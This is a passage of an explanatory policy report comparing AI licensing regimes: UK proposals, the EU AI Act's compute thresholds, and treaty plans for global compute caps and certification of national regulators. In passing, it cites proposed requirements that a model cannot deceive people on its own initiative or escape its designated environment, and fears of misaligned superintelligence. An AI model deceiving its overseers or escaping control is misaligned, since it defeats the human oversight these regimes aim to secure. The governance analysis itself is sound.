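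This plan was much smaller than Powell's. The commitments were mainly those 16 companies had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each company promised to assess the risks of its models, set out what level of risk would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level and have a procedure in case it did not. A law based on these promises would have made companies keep to their own safety plans, but they would not have needed permission to train a model, and the new public body would not have issued licenses. The Tony Blair Institute, which had consulted companies, academics and campaigners, argued that the AI Safety Institute should stay out of regulation because developers might stop trusting it. It also advised against writing compute thresholds into the act itself, so that officials could change them later.

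The government never introduced the bill. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness complained that the consultation had been delayed again and that the government said it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a bill would have done little about systems already in use, such as ChatGPT.

By the fall of 2026, Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, and pressure for a law had grown. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the existing law as "patchy and confused". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said only that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration (Narayan, 2026). On November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that Britain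 had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps. Four of these concern matters that a licensing authority would normally control: access to models before release, evidence of safety before release, limits on training and internal use, and the power to stop a deployment.

Burnham responded by seeking an international agreement first. On November 30 he gave a parliamentary committee four principles, which Byrne (2026) reproduces in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification of safety, and a focus on public benefit. None mentions a license or an amount of compute. Burnham hopes the G20 countries will adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027, and indicated that common principles should come before a British law, which has no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises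 international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In 2023 Labour had been ready to license developers without waiting for other countries.

On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected a legal duty to let independent experts test models before release, because developers might then withhold their best models from Britain, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

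Some evidence supports Reynolds's concern. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so avoiding one does not secure access. Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026 a US export control directive blocked non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS.

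Britain may yet gain some powers over AI developers through a cybersecurity law. On October 19, 2026, the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Elle Smith, who opposes the change, writes that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. A developer could come under the bill if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. The government describes a narrower aim of learning how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing more of them, with details to follow after consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The bill was still before Parliament in late November. Even on Smith's broader reading, these powers depend on who uses a model, and developers would not need approval for a training run, whatever its size.

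### How the EU arrived at two tiers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. For example, a system that screens job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. This worked poorly for a model such as GPT-4, whose developer cannot know all the ways others will use it. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill that was already well advanced.

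The European Parliament wanted stricter rules for AI developers than national governments did. In June 2023 it voted to impose duties on all developers of what it called foundation models, including registration in an EU database. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct. According to CSIS, nobody in the negotiations seriously considered the more drastic measures raised in California, such as requiring that models can be shut down or imposing duties on companies that supply computing power.

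The negotiators compromised in December 2023 by creating two tiers of duties. Every company that develops a general-purpose model and offers it on the market has some basic duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have several more. The compromise kept the binding rules that Parliament wanted for the most capable models and spared smaller developers most of the burden. A voluntary code of practice would supply the details.

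The EU negotiators needed a boundary between the tiers, and Biden's executive order had just provided an example. CSIS describes the order's threshold of 10^26 operations as a benchmark for the negotiators, who chose a figure ten times lower. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was above the EU's threshold but well below the American one, so the EU's upper tier could include a model already in use.

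By CSIS's count, Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's threshold of 10^25 therefore covers about six times as many of these models as a threshold of 10^26 would, and a cap at 10^25 would have prohibited all of them.

CSIS gives 10^23 operations as the start of the lower tier. That figure comes from guidelines the Commission issued in 2025 to help developers decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, not from the Act itself.

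### From threshold to supervision

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong in the upper tier once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will, whichever is earlier.

In practice, the notice can be due before training starts. The developer with 10,000 chips, for example, plans to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days and to sell the model in Europe. It knows when it sets aside the chips that the run will pass 10^25, so it should notify the Commission within two weeks of that decision. If it had instead planned a smaller run and extended it only at the last moment, it would pass 10^25 on about day 29 and have to notify the Commission by day 43. It does not have to pause training in either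 case while the Commission reads the notice.

A developer that wants to contest the classification presents its arguments with the notice and has to support them with the model's particular characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model stays in the upper tier. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP purely to work with some narrow kind of data might have a plausible case, but a leading chatbot would not.

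The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier when its training compute is below the threshold. This power partly answers the objection that better algorithms will produce dangerous models with less compute. The Commission may use it on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists, and it considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users. The model's provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

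The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act. The Act directs it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object within three months, a period they can extend by another three. As of mid-2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

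Providers in both tiers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. In the upper tier Article 55 adds four duties:

- to evaluate the model, including through red-teaming
- to assess and reduce systemic risks
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
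- to protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack

These duties are broad, and the Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. A company that has signed the code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. It must also have outsiders evaluate its models, unless the model is similar to one already found safe enough or the company cannot find suitable experts. CSIS reports that companies objected to this rule because the Act does not require outside evaluators. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write the code, said that companies should not "grade their own homework".

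These duties do not amount to a license, because a developer that meets them may train and release the model without waiting for approval. The Commission's main powers come afterwards. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and require the provider to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can have the provider restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, by contrast, a developer of a comparable model would have needed permits to train it, keep its weights and deploy it.

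The two systems also place the burden of delay on different parties. A slow licensing agency keeps the developer waiting, but under the AI Act the model is already in use, and the AI Office needs enough staff and expertise to catch up. The Act is therefore less burdensome for careful developers but gives the public less protection against a model that is dangerous from the day it is released.

The Act's duties on providers have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, when its powers to investigate, require changes and impose fines began. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027, to comply.

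Britain and the EU each developed only part of a licensing system. Labour proposed that developers obtain permission but never settled which models would require it. The EU set a numerical threshold to identify the models it would regulate, but required only notice and continued supervision. The EU's approach has proved easier to enact, perhaps because the companies it covers can go on training while they argue with the regulator.

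### Foreign developers and the European market

Most models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP come from outside the EU, chiefly from the United States and China. The AI Act still applies to their developers if they offer a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based and wherever they trained it. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there as a contact for the AI Office. If an American company ignores the rules, the Commission can fine it and have its model withdrawn from the market in all 27 EU countries.

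The Commission can do this without an agreement with Washington or Beijing. Byrne's reply to Reynolds relies on the same principle, although Britain has a smaller market and so less bargaining power. A developer may decide that selling in Britain is not worth a separate set of tests, but it would be more reluctant to give up the whole EU.

Legal scholars use the term "Brussels effect" for the global spread of EU rules through the EU's market. Companies sometimes find it simpler to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe, and other governments may then copy those rules. CSIS doubts that this explains why American state laws and the AI Act now resemble each other. It notes that Biden's order came before the final text of the Act, and that many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners helped write the rules on both sides of the Atlantic. The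 similarity between two laws is therefore weak evidence that one was the model for the other.

Regulating through market access also has limits that a treaty might not have. A company can avoid the AI Act by not offering its model in the EU. If the developer with the 10,000 chips trains in Texas and uses the model only in its own laboratory there, it has no obligations to the Commission, even if the run reaches 10^27 FLOP. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It does not require the American or Chinese government to limit training, inspect data centers or punish violators.

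A treaty would require governments to control the developers in their own territory, including those with no European customers. But it would bind only the countries that joined it, and they would have to agree on the limit first. The EU could set 10^25 FLOP as the condition for selling a model to Europeans without other countries' agreement.

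## The case for a global cap with national licensing below it

Supporters of a treaty go further than the national proposals because they doubt that anyone could run a licensing system for the most capable models. A license keeps people safe only if the official who grants it can tell a safe application from a dangerous one. If nobody can do that above a certain level of training compute, they argue, no licenses should be granted above that level. The ban would have to cover every country, because developers can move to one that lacks it. Below that level, where mistakes would do less harm, national regulators could still grant licenses.

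Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global cap with national licensing below it in the fall of 2023, in a policy paper for the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and an accompanying draft treaty. Later versions of both documents name only Miotti, who was affiliated with the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, still credits the treaty to Miotti and Wasil.

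### Why a license might not be enough

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how much a reactor may add to its neighbors' risk of cancer, and anyone building one must show that it will stay within the limit. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposes a similar standard for AI developers, who would have to provide "affirmative evidence" of safety. A company might have to show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, that the model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. But Miotti concedes that AI experts do not yet know how to show any of this. A regulator would therefore have to refuse every powerful model or relax the standard and guess which models are safe.

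The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group, takes the argument furthest. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject government licensing, among other approaches, citing the proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Since nobody knows how to give such a system reliably human values, they see no reason to expect a regulator or an international standards body to know.

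In 2023 the main alternative to regulation was the "responsible scaling policy", under which a company tests its own models for dangerous capabilities and decides how to respond to the results. Miotti objects that there is no complete list of dangerous scenarios to test against, and that people regularly discover new capabilities long after a model's release. A government license that relied on these tests would have the same weakness, although the company would no longer be judging itself.

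The decision also has to come before training. In *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while only a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Once other governments know that a dangerous model exists, its owner may have no way to prove that every copy is gone. A license that applies only to release, like the one in the Romney framework, therefore comes too late for a model that is dangerous in its developer's own hands. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it could help someone build a dangerous successor.

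Like the lawmakers before them, Scher and colleagues settle for compute as a measure because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute reaches a similar position in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Its chapter on preventing artificial general intelligence (AGI), "How to not build AGI," separates development that governments must prohibit from development they must manage. A prohibition needs as crisp a definition as possible and a practical way to check compliance, which a limit on the number of computing operations can provide. Powerful models below the prohibited level involve many gray areas, and Aguirre wants strong institutions, including licensing agencies, to manage them.

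Aguirre thinks the prohibition must be international because a developer can generally get around a local one by moving. Rivals abroad can also continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries stopped together but other countries did not, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Barnett therefore thinks almost any lasting restraint requires countries to verify one another's compliance. National licensing has a milder form of the same problem, since a developer that one regulator refuses can apply to another.

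This case depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome could be. If a mistaken license did about as much harm as approving a dangerous drug, most people would accept some mistakes in return for the benefits, as they do with drugs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a ban is usually not the best way to handle a dangerous technology. They make an exception here because they expect misaligned superintelligence to cause human extinction, and they argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify stopping.

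The case for a global cap also depends on where the danger begins, which nobody knows. Miotti and Wasil proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP for everyone. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level, according to Scher and colleagues, and none had caused a catastrophe. So 10^24 was too low for the methods of 2023, at least if the aim was to stop only dangerous models. Supporters would rather delay some useful models than set the limit too high, which they believe could be impossible to correct.

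### The draft treaty of 2023

The treaty text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) has two compute thresholds. Each member country would prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI systems above the "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. For systems between the "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, each country would require developers and users to show that they follow appropriate safeguards. A separate clause prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence at any amount of compute.

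The developer with 10,000 chips passes the lower threshold about four minutes into its run. It has to stop just before the end of the third day, when it reaches 10^24 FLOP. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, by contrast, a developer first has to register at 10^24 FLOP.

The ban on possession and use would have applied to existing models, since the draft has no exemption for them. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the cap, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw and delete it. The treaty would therefore have rolled the frontier back by about two years of growth in training compute, which is much harder to ask of a government than leaving the frontier where it is.

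The Danger Threshold is low as well. At 40 percent utilization, one chip like those in the earlier examples reaches 10^21 FLOP in 29 days, and renting it for that long costs about $1,250. A graduate student with a modest budget could therefore exceed the threshold, and the treaty would then require safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Miotti expects most AI development to stay below the threshold and proceed as usual, which may be true if one counts every small model.

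The policy paper and the treaty differ on who would supervise AI development between the two thresholds. In the paper, a developer must convince a national or international regulator that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. A new international body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would certify these regulators and run the only laboratory allowed to work above the cap. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes it as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Under the treaty, which does not mention certification, each country regulates its own developers, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith on an agency that would later verify compliance and adjust both thresholds.

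Proving a model safe is still difficult below the cap. If experts cannot show that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is safe, they may also have trouble with one trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. A regulator can assess applications more easily near the bottom of the band, where it can compare a new model with many older ones that people have used for years. Scher and colleagues report that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared innocuous. National licensing is therefore less credible the closer a model is to the cap, where a mistaken approval would matter most.

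Members would report how much advanced hardware they have in "large concentrations" and where it is. The draft does not define a large concentration, so a government could argue that a site with several hundred chips is exempt. The reporting procedure must allow others to check declared sites and detect secret ones, but the draft leaves independent investigators' right to enter a country to further negotiation. A member that suspects someone of building a highly dangerous system would report the case to the United Nations Security Council.

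Each country would also need to make an emergency plan and test it regularly. The government must be able to halt a training run before or immediately after the run crosses the cap, and to cut off public access to a dangerous model. Miotti suggests a drill every few months. In one exercise, the government would imagine that users had found a way to carry out serious cyberattacks with ChatGPT. It would then contact OpenAI and have the service withdrawn for a few minutes.

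The members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expects to fall as better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous. How fast they would have to fall is uncertain, because the estimates Barnett cites for how much less compute is needed each year to reach a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold. If the members lowered only the cap, even by a factor of three a year, it would reach the Danger Threshold in a little over six years and leave no band for national regulators to supervise. If they lowered both thresholds at that rate, the supervised band would after the same period begin at 10^18 FLOP, which would cost a little over a dollar in chip time at the price used earlier.

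The treaty sets minimum restrictions, and Article XI lets any country add stricter rules. A member could require licenses for runs below 10^21 FLOP, or base licenses on test results instead of compute, but it could not license a run above the cap.

Two features weaken the draft. It enters into force after only two countries ratify it, so it could start before its cap binds most of the world. Any member may also leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A former member with a 10,000-chip cluster could exceed the cap within three days of leaving.

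Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty adopts some of the principles of a related 2023 proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation.

### From one country's cap to a treaty

Miotti proposes starting the cap in one major country, probably the United States or Britain, without waiting for a treaty. That country would first ban training above a fixed amount of compute within its borders, for instance by executive order. Its government would then build an emergency system by registering all development above a threshold in a database, setting up a direct line to the companies involved and employing a small team to watch for danger.

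That country would also draft the treaty. The text would go to a second summit in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit. By November 2024, most of the major AI powers would have signed. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on advanced chips and possibly sanctions, while members would get technical help from the new organization.

If a ban in one place moves the work elsewhere, a plan that begins with one country relies on others signing soon, while the first country's lead and its control over chips might still hold. If the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated for 2025 is any guide, a year between the first ban and the signatures would have been too long without effective export controls.

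Governments did not follow the proposed schedule. Biden's order, signed two days before the summit opened, required reports only above a threshold a hundred times the proposed cap and did not prohibit any training. The second summit did take place in Seoul in May 2024, but it mainly produced voluntary commitments from companies. Miotti had already called this kind of outcome "insufficient". No country had adopted a compute cap by November 2024.

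### ControlAI's plan and its licenses

In October 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a longer plan by Miotti and colleagues that again puts national law first. In the first phase, countries would immediately adopt laws and create regulators strong enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would follow, to keep rivalry between countries from undoing those laws. In the last phase, researchers would work out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

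This plan allows much larger models than the 2023 treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, lists the plan with a ban above 10^27 FLOP and regulated development from 10^25 FLOP. A run at the cap would cost about $1.25 billion at the chip price used earlier. Grok 4, which used about half as much compute as the cap allows, would have needed a license under this plan and would have been illegal under the 2023 treaty.

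Koopmanschap and Barten find that only two of the eight proposals, ControlAI's and Aguirre's, include licenses for developers or users. Two others require an authority to approve training runs in advance. The rest concentrate on finding and monitoring chips, and would need separate national rules on what developers may do with the chips.

In 2025 ControlAI turned the national part of its plan into short briefs for lawmakers. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* exists in one version for Britain, one for the United States and one for any other country. All of them propose the same licenses, with small differences in the conditions:

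- A training license covers models above 10^25 FLOP. The applicant must present detailed plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut down a system that proved unacceptably dangerous.
- A compute license covers cloud companies and data centers that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s. They must track their hardware and verify their customers.
- An application license covers developers who build on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if they do not significantly increase its capabilities.

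The compute license is meant to stop anyone from doing a large training run at a site the regulator does not know about. The threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s corresponds to about 100 chips of the kind in the earlier examples, and is a thousandth of the cluster threshold in Biden's order. A site exactly at the line, running at full speed without interruption, would need:

10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, to reach 10^25 FLOP

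10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP

At a more realistic utilization of 40 percent, reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about eight years and reaching 10^24 takes about 290 days. The compute license therefore works well with the training license. Nobody is likely to spend eight years on one model, so a developer who wants to pass 10^25 FLOP needs a site large enough to require its own license. The compute license works much less well with the 2023 treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a developer could break that cap in under ten months at a site just below the licensing threshold. Ten unlicensed sites working together could reach 10^25 FLOP in 116 days at full speed, if the developer could train one model across all of them without losing much efficiency.

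A global cap would need national regulators partly because satellites can miss small data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. A site with 100 chips could be in an ordinary office building. Finding it requires the power to examine sales records, make owners report and send the police if they do not, which national governments already have.

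The briefs fit the licenses to each country's institutions. In Britain, ControlAI would put the AI Security Institute in charge of licensing, relying on Labour's earlier promise to put the institute on a legal footing. For the United States, ControlAI prefers a new independent agency outside the Commerce Department. Commissioners from both parties would run it, and the companies it regulates would pay for it through fees, as drug companies do for the Food and Drug Administration. Companies seeking a US application license would also have to declare their product's purpose and sector. This requirement is meant to stop them from getting a general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then selling it for others.

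If several countries adopted the briefs, developers would face the same thresholds in each without a treaty. But each country would have its own board with the power to change those thresholds, and nothing in the briefs requires one board to match another's changes. A government that wanted to attract developers could raise its training threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

The briefs contain no compute cap. Their bans depend on capabilities and apply even to models too small to need a license. A model must not surpass human intelligence at general tasks, escape from its designated environment or improve other AI systems, and nobody may develop one without a robust argument that it will not use its dangerous capabilities. To enforce these bans, the regulator has to judge what a model can do, and part of the case for a cap is that such judgments are unreliable. The ban on AI that improves other AI systems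 is also so broad that, read literally, it could cover the coding assistants developers use to write software for their next models.

### Aguirre's higher cap

The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which Duncan Cass-Beggs and others published in 2024, divides AI development in a similar way. It suggests leaving low-risk AI without internationally coordinated rules and licensing higher-risk AI under common safety standards. Very high-risk systems would be confined to a joint international laboratory, and work on systems that pose an extreme risk to humanity would stop until adequate safety measures existed.

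Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes two caps for such a scheme, 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model output and 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a system produces its outputs. The speed limit matters because an operator can make a model more capable, or too fast for people to follow, by giving it more computing power after training. Biden's order had also used 10^20 FLOP/s as its reporting threshold for clusters.

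Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* count the compute used to train a larger model toward the total for any smaller model trained on its output. Otherwise a company could nominally stay under the cap by passing the abilities of one model on to another.

National authorities would do most of the regulating, below the cap. Aguirre sorts models by three properties: autonomy, generality, and whether they match human experts at what they do best. GPT-4 counts as strong only in generality, so its developer would have had to report the compute but would not have needed permission to train it. A model with two of the properties would have to be registered before training, and would need independent audits and an approved safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low) before deployment. For a model with all three, the national authority would have to approve a safety and security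 plan before training.

To be deployed, a model with all three properties must have an off switch that nobody can remove and a guarantee that the risk of major harm stays within bounds. No developer can currently give such a guarantee for a highly capable model, so in practice this top tier may work as a ban, much like the tier of extremely high concern in the Center for AI Policy's bill. Aguirre needs a tier this strict because the compute cap is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to cause severe harm, unless governments set it quite low.

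Aguirre also expects licensing agencies to take years to establish, and notes that the EU took about three and a half years to get from a proposal to a law in force. Until an agency exists, courts could hold developers strictly liable for harm from models with all three properties, so they would have to pay even if they had not been careless. After that, a developer that follows the agency's rules would face ordinary liability.

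The chips themselves could enforce part of the licensing. Under Aguirre's plan, hardware in a cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to continue computing, and would stop if the permission did not arrive. A regulator could thus license a fixed number of operations without relying on the developer to stop at the limit.

The plan starts in the United States, and Miotti's could too. The government would ask every company that is based there, does business there or uses American-made chips to halt training runs that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It would warn other countries that it may lift the pause if they refuse to take similar steps. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. The United States, China and other countries that can manufacture advanced chips would then negotiate an agency resembling the International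 Atomic Energy Agency. Members would write the agency's compute limits into their own laws, and the agency could lower the limits as algorithms improve or raise them if safety research succeeds.

### MIRI's low cap

The agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, keeps the cap at 10^24 FLOP, the figure Miotti and Wasil had chosen two years earlier. MIRI's *Summary* notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount by 2025. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

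Unlike the 2023 draft, MIRI's agreement lets people keep using existing models. A company could still offer GPT-4 to its customers, but it could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train it further. This greatly reduces the immediate economic cost of a cap, since businesses would keep the AI tools they already have.

Training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the cap require permission. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $12,500 with the chips and prices used earlier. The member country reports each run beforehand to a new international organization, the Coalition Technical Body, and hands over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data center, must then approve the run in writing. They check that the developer uses only training methods from an approved list. If the model shows worrying capabilities during training,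 the organization can order a pause.

The requirement for US and Chinese consent is in effect a license, but no national regulator grants it. A French university that wanted to train a model using 10^23 FLOP would need both countries' consent, and France could not overrule either of them. The stated justification is the two countries' lead in AI and their distrust of each other. Other governments may find this arrangement hard to accept.

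Under the agreement, the Coalition Technical Body may authorize supervised exceptions to the cap for self-driving vehicles, medical technology, safety tests and other activities it considers safe. The United States and China can each veto an exception.

To enforce the limits, countries would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities within 120 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, if they used a faster number format and ran at 50 percent utilization. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. This 16-chip threshold is about a sixth of ControlAI's threshold for a compute license.

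MIRI's proposed agreement would also restrict research, which the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 did not attempt. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a cap on compute alone would work for only a few years before ordinary computers could be used to build dangerous AI. Each country would therefore prohibit work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI and appoint an agency to enforce the ban. Enforcing it is the main new role the agreement gives to national regulators.

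Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They describe the United States and China starting with joint declarations, notifying each other of major training runs, testing ways to verify limits and only then agreeing on a ban. The domestic measures they list for the near term include a government team to assess AI models and better information from companies, but no licensing agency.

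The plans leave very different amounts of room for national licensing:

| Plan | Developers need permission or must prove safeguards | Ban | Who decides below the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, 2023 | From 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | National regulators |
| *A Narrow Path* | From 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | National regulators at first, with international oversight later |
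| ControlAI's briefs, 2025 | From 10^25 FLOP; sites above 10^17 FLOP/s | Based on capability | National regulators |
| Keep the Future Human | Based on capability | Above 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP/s in operation | National regulators |
| MIRI's agreement | From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors |

A country cannot simply adopt one of these plans as a step toward another. Suppose Britain followed ControlAI's brief and built an agency to license training runs above 10^25 FLOP. If Britain later joined MIRI's agreement, or the treaty that Miotti and Wasil drafted, every run the agency was set up to license would be illegal. The agency's records of data centers above 10^17 FLOP/s would still be useful, because inspectors would need to know where the chips are.

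## The case for certifying each country's licensing system

Other plans from 2023 and 2024 would have each country's own agency license its developers and an international body check the agency's work. If a country licensed developers carelessly, others would stop buying its AI products and stop selling it chips. Supporters of this approach, called jurisdictional certification, think it could spread sound licensing around the world without a fixed limit on everyone's training.

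The most detailed version of the proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023), describes it as extending a "standards, licensing, and liability regime" to the global level. Its 12 authors, two of them Microsoft employees, expected leading countries to develop domestic systems that combined legal liability with licensing or something close to it. An international organization could then certify the national regulators.

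### Why check governments instead of companies

Supporters of certification, like supporters of a cap, worry that developers will move to countries with weaker rules and that governments will relax their rules to attract them. A cap prevents this by imposing the same limit on everyone. Certification would set a minimum standard for every regulator but let each country be stricter and keep its own rules on matters such as privacy. Trager and colleagues expect governments to agree most easily on threats to public safety, where their interests overlap most.

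Certification also requires less of the countries that join. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would require members to give up existing models, while a certified country could keep them and go on building larger ones as long as its regulator applied the standard. That makes it easier to begin with a small group. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could found the organization and use their trade rules to draw in the rest. Miotti's plan also relied on export controls against countries that stayed out, but the same trade pressure should achieve more when countries have to give up less to join.

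Certification would also help protect secrets. To judge a frontier model, an evaluator may need to see its inner workings and how the developer trained it. An international inspector could pass that information to a rival country. Some historians believe governments used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to learn nuclear secrets. Under certification, American officials would examine American companies, Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones, and the international body would examine only the regulators. Under MIRI's agreement, by contrast, training code would go to an international body.

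This protection is incomplete because the people writing the standard need to know what is possible at the frontier. Suppose an American company finds an algorithm that achieves a given capability with a tenth of the compute. A licensing threshold of 10^24 FLOP should then drop to 10^23, but the United States would not want to tell other countries why. It could recommend the lower figure without explaining it, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. The other members might not be persuaded, and Trager and colleagues do not expect such procedures to solve the problem fully.

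A national regulator can also act faster than an international one. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, whose members often have opposing interests. A domestic agency can suspend a company's license without waiting for them to agree.

Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits each government's system for overseeing airlines but does not license pilots itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds the country falls short of ICAO standards. China accepts foreign flight crew licenses only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. Trager and colleagues also draw on the bodies that oversee shipping and combat money laundering. They cite fewer air accidents and wider compliance as signs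 that the model can work.

### What a certified country would have to license

Trager and colleagues call the new body the International AI Organization (IAIO). It could adopt many different standards. In the example they develop, each country has to issue three kinds of license:

- A model license covers developing and deploying a model above a compute threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP. The developer describes the training method, data and hardware in advance, and the company or an outside evaluator assesses the risks. The regulator also controls access to the finished model.
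- A company license covers firms that train models with more than a certain amount of compute. The regulator looks at their security, their record of compliance and how they share models.
- A data center license covers sites above a certain size, such as 1,000 data-center chips. Operators must account for their chips, refuse unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

The two sample figures are poorly matched. With the chips and the 40 percent utilization used earlier, a site with 1,000 chips delivers 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s and reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. The developer would need a model license to go further, but the site would be just small enough that its operator would not have to report the run.

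Trager and colleagues want new liability laws alongside licensing, because people harmed by an AI system in the United States may struggle to show that they have the right to sue.

Trager and colleagues' plan covers only civilian AI, which means everything except what a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defense or intelligence. They start with civilian AI because private companies do most frontier work and arms control is slow. But a government could take a project out of the system by moving it into a military laboratory. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would cover both civilian and military AI.

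### From application to loss of certification

Norvania is an imaginary country with one data center of 3,000 chips, two AI startups and a car industry that exports most of its output. The rules below come from Trager and colleagues, but the events are fictional.

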